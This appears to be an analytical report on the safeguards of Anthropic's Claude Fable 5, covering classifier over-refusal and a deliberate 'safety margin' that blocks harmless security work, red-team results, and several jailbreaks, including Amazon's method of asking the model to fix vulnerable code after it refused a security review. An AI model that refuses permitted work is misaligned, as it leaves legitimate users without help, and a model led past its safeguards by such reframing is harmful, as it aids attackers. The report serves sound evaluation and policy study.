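Anthropic gave vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The system card lists a fourth target, help with building frontier AI models, but Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), does not mention it.

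When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves, and flagged requests fail until they do.

The cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activity, and a separate language model then checks only what the probe flags, so requests the probe misses never reach the second stage. Whether a flagged conversation is blocked depends on the results of both stages.

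After the model returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, attacking a client's network to test its security | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
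| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic calls blocking probably harmless requests a "safety margin". This makes dangerous requests less likely to get through but inconveniences legitimate users. Overall, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, although most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

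Axios also overstated the case when it wrote that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. In a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1% of the time and Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8%. The two models differ much more in turning a flaw into a working attack. An attacker stopped by the new classifiers can still use Opus 4.8, which has its own weaker safeguards, so the classifiers block access only to the capabilities Mythos 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8.

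### A standard measured in days

Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not expect the classifiers to be perfect, but did expect them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This expectation is clearer than the "significant obstacles" it had promised for Claude Opus 4, because it specifies the kind of attacker and the length of the attack. It is close to the UK AI Security Institute's measure of how many hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

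The standard still doesn't define what counts as a failure. Anthropic probably meant universal jailbreaks, since it then promised a quick update if anyone published one. But a reader could also think that a narrow jailbreak ("task-specific" in the card's terms) found on the first afternoon would violate the standard.

Anthropic also did not present the standard as a condition of release. Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic did not say what result would have led it to delay the release.

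### The tests before release

Anthropic wrote a set of hacking tasks for most testers, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill. The table lists the testers and what each one attacked.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
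|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
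| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Not stated separately | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

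The public bounty supplied the most attempts, but it did not test Fable 5. Participants faced the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 uses, but with a probe trained on Opus 4.8. Since the probe determines what reaches the classifier, the bounty would not have revealed a weakness in Fable 5's own probe. Using Opus 4.8 was a reasonable way to have many people test before release without giving them the new model, and Anthropic disclosed the substitution in the card.

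The 1,000 hours are Anthropic's estimate. That is an average of about 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were probably quick tries that the safeguards blocked almost immediately. Finding no universal jailbreak in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about one every 330 hours.

In Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025, participants found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour bounty would find none about 76% of the time. The new safeguards may be much stronger than the old ones, and the two tests covered different subjects, but the bounty result alone can't establish an improvement.

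The combined hours of many people also differ from the attack described in Anthropic's standard. If 200 people spend five hours each, no one person has attacked for several days. The participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic listed both limits in the card.

The private bounty did test Fable 5, but its 2,000 submissions were too few to add much evidence. At the public bounty's success rate of two in 100,000, that many submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average. The absence of successes was almost certain even if Fable 5 was no harder to jailbreak than the Opus 4.8 version.

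### The automated attacker

The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without refusals that could split a task into smaller pieces and start again after a block. With each model's default safeguards on, it completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that Fable 5's classifiers stop much more than those of earlier Claude models.

Part of the drop may be because Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block more borderline work. Most of the tasks were simple, according to an Anthropic chart caption, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated red-teamers. If those red-teamers resembled the attacker in the test, Fable 5 may have done better than it would against an unfamiliar attacker, as probably happened in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

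Anthropic argued that the remaining 5% did not indicate a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. That argument is fair, but the inclusion of such tasks also limits what readers can conclude about serious attacks from the other 95%.

### The expert testers

The UK institute's results are the most relevant to the standard, because its experts attacked the safeguards that Anthropic was about to launch. Within a few hours, they developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they extended it to longer agentic tasks. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but the institute could not reliably get it to complete a full attack.

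The institute called these interim results from a compressed test and was still working on the attack when Fable 5 came out. It warned that the time it had spent did not measure relative robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. That time therefore can't be compared with the six hours it had needed for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

The test therefore did not establish whether the safeguards met the several-days standard for universal jailbreaks. The safeguards were still preventing complete attacks when the institute reported, but the institute had been attacking them for only about two days and was making progress.

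Trajectory Labs, which worked for longer, had already found a way past an earlier version of the safeguards. It took five days to adapt this method to the launch settings, and could then make Opus 4.8 exploit a Firefox vulnerability. It spent about five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a published technique, but made limited progress and found no universal jailbreak. This is the best support for the standard in the card, although it comes from one firm that mainly attacked a different model.

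The Firefox exploit deserves more attention than most narrow successes because, if the same approach worked on Fable 5, the attacker would have a model about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to complete such an exploit. Anthropic did not report whether anyone had tried the approach on Fable 5. It wrote in a caption in the launch post that it had seen no successful jailbreak of complex tasks on its "production system", which is compatible with the Firefox result only because Trajectory Labs had used Opus 4.8.

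### Results on ordinary requests

Fable 5's typical-case results look very different. Anthropic tested harmful and sensitive but acceptable requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | | 0.03% | |
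| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |

Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on harmful requests. The difference was larger than the reported margins of error, though Anthropic averaged the Opus results over runs with and without extended thinking. A rule that a new model must do at least as well as the last one on ordinary harmful requests might have blocked Fable 5, despite its much stronger resistance to cyber attacks. The two results are compatible because most of the 16 policy areas have nothing to do with hacking.

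The new classifiers made no measurable difference to the harmless-response rate. Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested without deployment safeguards, scored within the margin of error of Fable 5. The 96.94% figure therefore provides almost no information about the safeguards on which the release depended.

Anthropic measured the 0.01% over-refusal rate with the switch to Opus 4.8 active, so a harmless request that Opus answered would not count as a refusal. The API's default settings would block that request instead. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often a biologist or security engineer would not get the model they had paid for, which Anthropic warned would happen to some users.

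Ordinary cyber requests triggered the classifiers. In a benchmark of exploit development, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that the classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on its cyber tests, and noted beside the chart that nobody had tried to evade them. Without the note, a reader could mistake this typical-case result for an adversarial one.

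Fable 5's weakest result in the card's tests of harmful conversations was on suicide and self-harm. In multi-message test conversations through the API, it responded appropriately 58% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview, though the samples were small. On Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds instructions, the rate was 96%. Anthropic disclosed the decline, but a release decision based only on jailbreak tests would have missed it. Developers who built on the API without similar instructions would have exposed their users to the weaker responses.

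### What "no universal jailbreak" covered

Anthropic claimed in its launch post that the bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It added that outside organisations had found none on long agentic tasks "so far", although the UK institute had made progress towards one. It also said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible.

The launch post was still less accurate than the card. The card's "on the order of 1,000 hours" became "over 1,000 hours" in the post, which may have been true by 9 June, since the card's count stopped on 5 June. Anthropic no longer mentioned that the public had attacked Opus 4.8. It also limited the statement about outside testers to long agentic tasks, which left out the institute's quickest success, the jailbreak for single questions.

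Anthropic made a broader claim on 12 June, when a US government order led it to withdraw the model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that testers had attacked Fable's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total" and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The statement did not mention the institute's progress.

Press reports introduced further errors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* said the 1,000 hours were spent testing Fable 5's own safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* described one bounty as two exercises. Quartz (2026) repeated the larger figure but left out Anthropic's internal teams.

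| Account | Hours | Target | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | On the order of 1,000 | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Public bounty participants |
| Launch post | Over 1,000 | "Our classifiers" | External bug bounty |
| eWeek | Over 1,000 | Fable 5 | External red-teamers, plus a separate bounty |
| Statement of 12 June | Thousands | Fable's safeguards | US government, UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff |
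| Quartz | Thousands | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, UK institute and outside organisations |

The claim of "thousands of hours" may be true, but the card doesn't give enough information to check it. The outside efforts with a stated length add up to little more than 1,100 hours, counting each day as eight hours of one person's work. The rest would have to come from Anthropic's staff, larger teams, or testers whose hours Anthropic did not publish. Most of the hours that can be counted were also spent on Opus 4.8.

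Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak also changed. The launch post defined it as one that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present", and the institute's attack clearly fell short of that. The statement of 12 June defined it as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". A jailbreak that gets the model to answer single questions about both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities might meet this newer definition, depending on how many kinds of question it worked for and how often. Neither Anthropic nor the institute gave those figures in the card, so Anthropic's flat denial was harder to justify under the newer definition.

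All of these tests concerned cybersecurity, and the launch post contains no jailbreak results for the biology and chemistry classifiers. eWeek was therefore wrong to say that testers had looked for a way to unlock the model completely and failed. Willison said the claim was about "Claude Mythos", but partners get that model with the cyber safeguards lifted, so they don't need to jailbreak those safeguards.

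Anthropic's wording improved again on 30 June by specifying the model and the date. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 "at the time of writing" and that experts were still looking. But the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before the withdrawal, so the extra weeks added less evidence than they seem to.

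At launch, the evidence supported a statement like this one, which is no longer than the sentence about 1,000 hours: "No tester has found a single method that reliably makes Fable 5 complete many kinds of long cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual harmful questions within hours and is making progress on longer tasks."

Anthropic concluded in the card that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is reasonable for complete attacks but too strong for single questions. Its later claim that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of "any previously deployed model" went even further beyond the evidence, because the automated test compared only Claude models, the unnamed partner used public jailbreaks, and the UK institute had warned against comparing its result with those for other models.

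The press was also sometimes more confident than Anthropic. SecurityWeek wrote that outside red-teaming had "failed to uncover critical bypasses", even though one firm had produced a Firefox exploit on a close substitute.

### Jailbreak claims after release

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's supposed system prompt.

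Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It said that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals, a familiar weakness of language models, but not the separate classifiers. A review of recent use found no sign that anyone had evaded the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 could explain how answers from another model ended up in the screenshots. Such answers may still be harmful, but they give an attacker nothing that Opus 4.8 didn't already offer. The system prompt is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

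In its reply, Anthropic defined a true jailbreak strictly, as one that bypasses the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Refusal training is also a safeguard, and Anthropic largely conceded that Pliny had overcome it. The screenshots therefore make a narrow jailbreak plausible, but they don't establish a universal one or a failure of the classifiers. Anthropic's account of the outputs came from its own review, so it isn't independent confirmation.

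Anthropic had said that it expected jailbreaks of Fable 5 and wanted to make the serious ones slow and expensive. Some reports treated the failure of the model's safeguards as settled, which neither the public evidence nor that aim supports. The headline of Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) announced that someone had extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes from the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, described guardrails meant to ensure that nobody could use Fable 5 to create cyberattacks and wrote that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

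A less publicised test produced more useful numbers. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on the first day. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall called 11 a minimum because the withdrawal had cut the testing short, so the fall from 91 may be partly due to less testing.

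0DIN sells a scanner for finding such weaknesses. Hall did not say how large the catalogue was, what kinds of harm were involved or what counted as success. The 11 jailbreaks may all have concerned subjects that the new classifiers did not cover. Anthropic had not claimed that Fable 5 resisted every known jailbreak, which these 11 would contradict. The unnamed partner's result of zero applied only to cyber requests and 30 particular techniques.

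When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. This invitation and the new list of what the classifiers should block made later claims easier to assess, because a researcher could now show that an answer came from Fable 5 and fell into a prohibited category. If Anthropic had published the list on 9 June, readers could have applied the same test to Pliny's screenshots.

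## Claude Fable 5: the recall over one jailbreak and the severity scale that followed

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the version with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night. The government had acted on a jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported and Anthropic thought was trivial. There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a severity scale.

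### From the order to redeployment

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

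The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access inside the United States also counts as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off access for everyone.

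The government apparently intended its order to make the model unavailable. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Amodei said the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

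On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

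### What Amazon's researchers showed

The best public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review it. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, plus new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs.

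Most people who ask a model to fix code have innocent reasons. But *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker might use the same process to find weaknesses in other people's software.

Anthropic's first description of the finding was incomplete. On 12 June, it said the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Writing such code is more serious than identifying a vulnerability, so the omission made the finding look less serious than it was.

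Anthropic also tested weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that an attacker would have gained nothing from the specific results in Amazon's report. It is much weaker evidence about what the technique could do with harder code, because Fable 5 can't show an advantage on flaws that every model can find. Easy tasks can test whether a safeguard blocks a request, but they can't measure uplift.

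A jailbreak can be serious even if it has done little so far. thezvi compares this to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the problem is that the bear is out. He doesn't think this objection applies here, and proposes a test. Someone would take valuable, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the technique would probably provide little uplift.

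Anthropic's June post reports no such test. It states that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That fits the results in Amazon's report, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about everything the technique might do.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that only the guardrails separate the public from Mythos's hacking abilities, and said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past them. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration wanted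 to lift the order as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

Sacks is right on his main point that a guarded version of a dangerous model is only as safe as its guardrails. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It claimed that Fable 5's safeguards kept it from offering such unique offensive capabilities. An official who hears that someone has bypassed those safeguards has good reason to worry, even before knowing what that person obtained.

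A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. thezvi considers the jailbreak claim baseless but still thinks, as a matter of political realism, that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued its case.

The argument is weaker on how serious this bypass was. Sacks said a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. That is true, but Amazon's report, as Moussouris describes it, contained no such bypass. Kahn points out that the technique did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, finding several vulnerabilities and combining them into an attack without human help.

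The order was also broader than this argument supports. Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had the model without its cyber safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. The administration refused a British request for an exemption. As thezvi warned, this could shut out the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts were still working on their own attack on Fable 5 when it launched. If the institute was shut out, the order interrupted some of the work most likely to show how weak the safeguards were.

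Other motives may have played a part. Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Sacks denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration. However, an unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic might have made matters worse by consulting her. These possible motives make it hard to infer a technical threshold from the order.

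### Recalls over narrow jailbreaks

Anthropic argued on 12 June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. This is probably right if, as Anthropic described the standard, one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall. By the end of 2025, the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, and narrow ones are easier to find.

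But the government may have had a narrower standard in mind. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That suggests a rule only for models at or above Mythos's level, which affected only Anthropic in June. The warning about an industry-wide halt was therefore exaggerated at the time, although it would become more accurate as other companies reached that level.

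Critics argued that Anthropic had helped set this standard with its own warnings. Sacks accused the company of inconsistency for lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, then keeping a consumer version online after hearing of a jailbreak. Willison, whom thezvi quotes, was more sympathetic to Anthropic but described a similar problem. He said officials without technical backgrounds had heard for months that models able to craft cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

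Some of Anthropic's defenders contradicted its warnings. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, calling for an end to the controls. Kahn quotes its argument that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good at these tasks", meaning finding flaws and turning them into exploits. This claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 wrote working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. It is stronger for finding flaws in source code, where other models could match what Amazon got from Fable 5. Moussouris also signed the letter, but she said her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their signatures are evidence about AI models in general, not about this jailbreak.

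A company can warn that an unguarded model is uniquely dangerous and also call one particular jailbreak minor without contradicting itself. But after giving that warning, it should expect officials to doubt the second claim, and it needs to have its evidence ready. Anthropic's statement on 12 June named only one rival model, GPT-5.5, that could match the results, and the full comparison appeared 18 days later.

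A better rule would require less evidence for a pause than for a recall. A credible report of a bypass in a model this capable could justify pausing access for a few days while a government institute ran the kind of comparison that thezvi proposes. A longer withdrawal would require evidence of uplift. Even a short pause is disruptive, since Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people have access to the model, but it would have been much less disruptive than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. The rule would also make policy more predictable. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said the administration's handling of AI illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as CyberScoop reported.

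### The fix

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases". In a very small share of cases, the model may still give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic claims the 99% figure only for this technique, and it did not say how many cases it tested or whether they included variations on the original requests.

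Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. For code like Amazon's, the fix mostly changes which model answers. It adds real protection only for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and nobody had publicly shown that the technique worked on those.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests she was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, at least for this technique. She was right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

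Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, its opinion counts against the recall as well as for the model's return. Anthropic gave no attack success rate, number of hours or description of the attackers to support the phrase, and readers have only its account of CAISI's opinion. According to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

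Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) stated that CAISI had "independently verified" the 99% figure, a claim Anthropic had not made.

### The safety margin and its cost

The false alarms are partly deliberate, because the classifiers also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

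An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose users send a million requests about cybersecurity and 1,000 are harmful. With a small margin, the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. With a large margin, it blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The large margin stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. This could be worthwhile if the harmful requests would help someone attack a power grid, but not if they would only reveal flaws that other models can find.

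A wide margin also produces more jailbreaks. Besides universal jailbreaks and narrow harmful ones, Anthropic recognises minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests in the margin or sometimes ambiguous ones. It considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor. Fable 5 had refused to review code for security issues, a task other models perform without a workaround. If Anthropic had set a narrower margin, Fable 5 would have reviewed the code and Amazon would not have reported a jailbreak.

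A developer who decides what belongs in the margin can describe almost any breach as minor after the fact. Anthropic reduced this danger by publishing its list of what the classifiers should block, though only after the dispute. The list is still open to argument because it rates finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and as high-risk if they can't easily do so. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

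### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale together with the list. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
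| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

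The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. It promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

Adding the scores makes sense if each one works roughly like a logarithm. Suppose that the harm from a jailbreak is proportional to its capability gain (G), breadth (B), ease of weaponisation (E) and discoverability (D) multiplied together. Then:

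log(harm) = log G + log B + log E + log D + a constant

If G is zero, the harm is zero whatever the other values are, but adding scores would not reflect this. Anthropic handles this with a separate rule that ends the scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 if the capability gain scores zero.

The provisional level is a minimum. Assessors can raise it if they think the scores understate the real risk, but they can't lower it. For example, they can raise it if an output is especially dangerous, if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes the overall risk much worse.

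The Firefox exploit that Trajectory Labs obtained from Opus 4.8 before Fable 5's launch shows why assessors need this option. Suppose the same approach had worked on Fable 5, but only for that vulnerability. It might score high on capability gain, but it would score zero on breadth, and low on discoverability because expert testers took days to develop it. The total could be modest even though the attacker would have a working exploit for a major browser, so an assessor could raise the level because of that output.

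### Log4Shell and the Amazon jailbreak

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. In its examples, a jailbreak's severity depends on what attackers' other tools can already do. Two of them are set in December 2021, when Log4Shell became public. Someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool can do, so the jailbreak is severe. In another example, someone gets the same result from a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

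By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak rates CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was adequate. The technique was very simple and the press had described it publicly, but neither fact changes the rating.

But if an assessor thought that Fable 5 had a slight advantage over the weaker models and scored the capability gain as 1, the other three scores would then count, and all of them could be high. That one-point change could move the jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to near the top. The scale is most sensitive where the government and Anthropic disagreed, so it probably would not have settled their dispute without an agreed test for when the gain is zero.

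### Who sets the baseline

The capability gain depends on which existing tools the assessor chooses for comparison. In the draft, these include scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Anthropic's June post also includes weaker AI models, some of which Anthropic releases itself.

The results on the Firefox test, all without safeguards, show how quickly this baseline can move.

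| Model | Working exploits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable public Claude model before Fable 5 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, released in July | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% |

In June, a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities would have given an attacker a lead of 79.6 percentage points over Opus 4.8. After July, the lead over Opus 5 would have been only 36 points, although the attacker could have done just as much damage with Mythos 5 as before.

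This comparison assumes that attackers can use Opus 5 without its safeguards. The public version of Opus 5 also has classifiers, so the realistic baseline is what attackers can get from it despite them. The draft does not specify whether assessors should compare a jailbroken model with other models as sold or after a jailbreak. If they compare it with other jailbroken models, every weakly guarded model on the market lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks elsewhere. For example, five companies could each report a CJS-0 jailbreak because the other four companies' models had the same flaw.

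A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking information that any scanner provides protects nobody. It can't show that the overall risk is acceptable, for the same reason that a comparison with existing models couldn't by itself show that gpt-oss was safe. Assessors could publish a second score measured against the tools available on a fixed date, much as OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021. If the first score fell while the second held steady, readers could see that the jailbreak was still as dangerous, but that more of the help it gave was now available from other tools.

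### The developer's interest in low scores

A company whose model has been jailbroken benefits from a low severity score. The rule against lowering the provisional level limits what the company can do only after someone has chosen the four scores. A company that wanted a low result could score the capability gain as zero without breaking the rule.

Resilient Cyber compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and raises the same concern that readers will doubt a scale owned by AI companies, as they would doubt software vendors' ratings of their own flaws. It recommends moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The article's author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, and so also has a stake in the recommendation.

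The article's other lesson from CVSS is that a severity score leaves out context, such as whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system can do. For such reasons, the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. The same jailbreak matters much more in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot, but the CJS scale has no axis for this difference.

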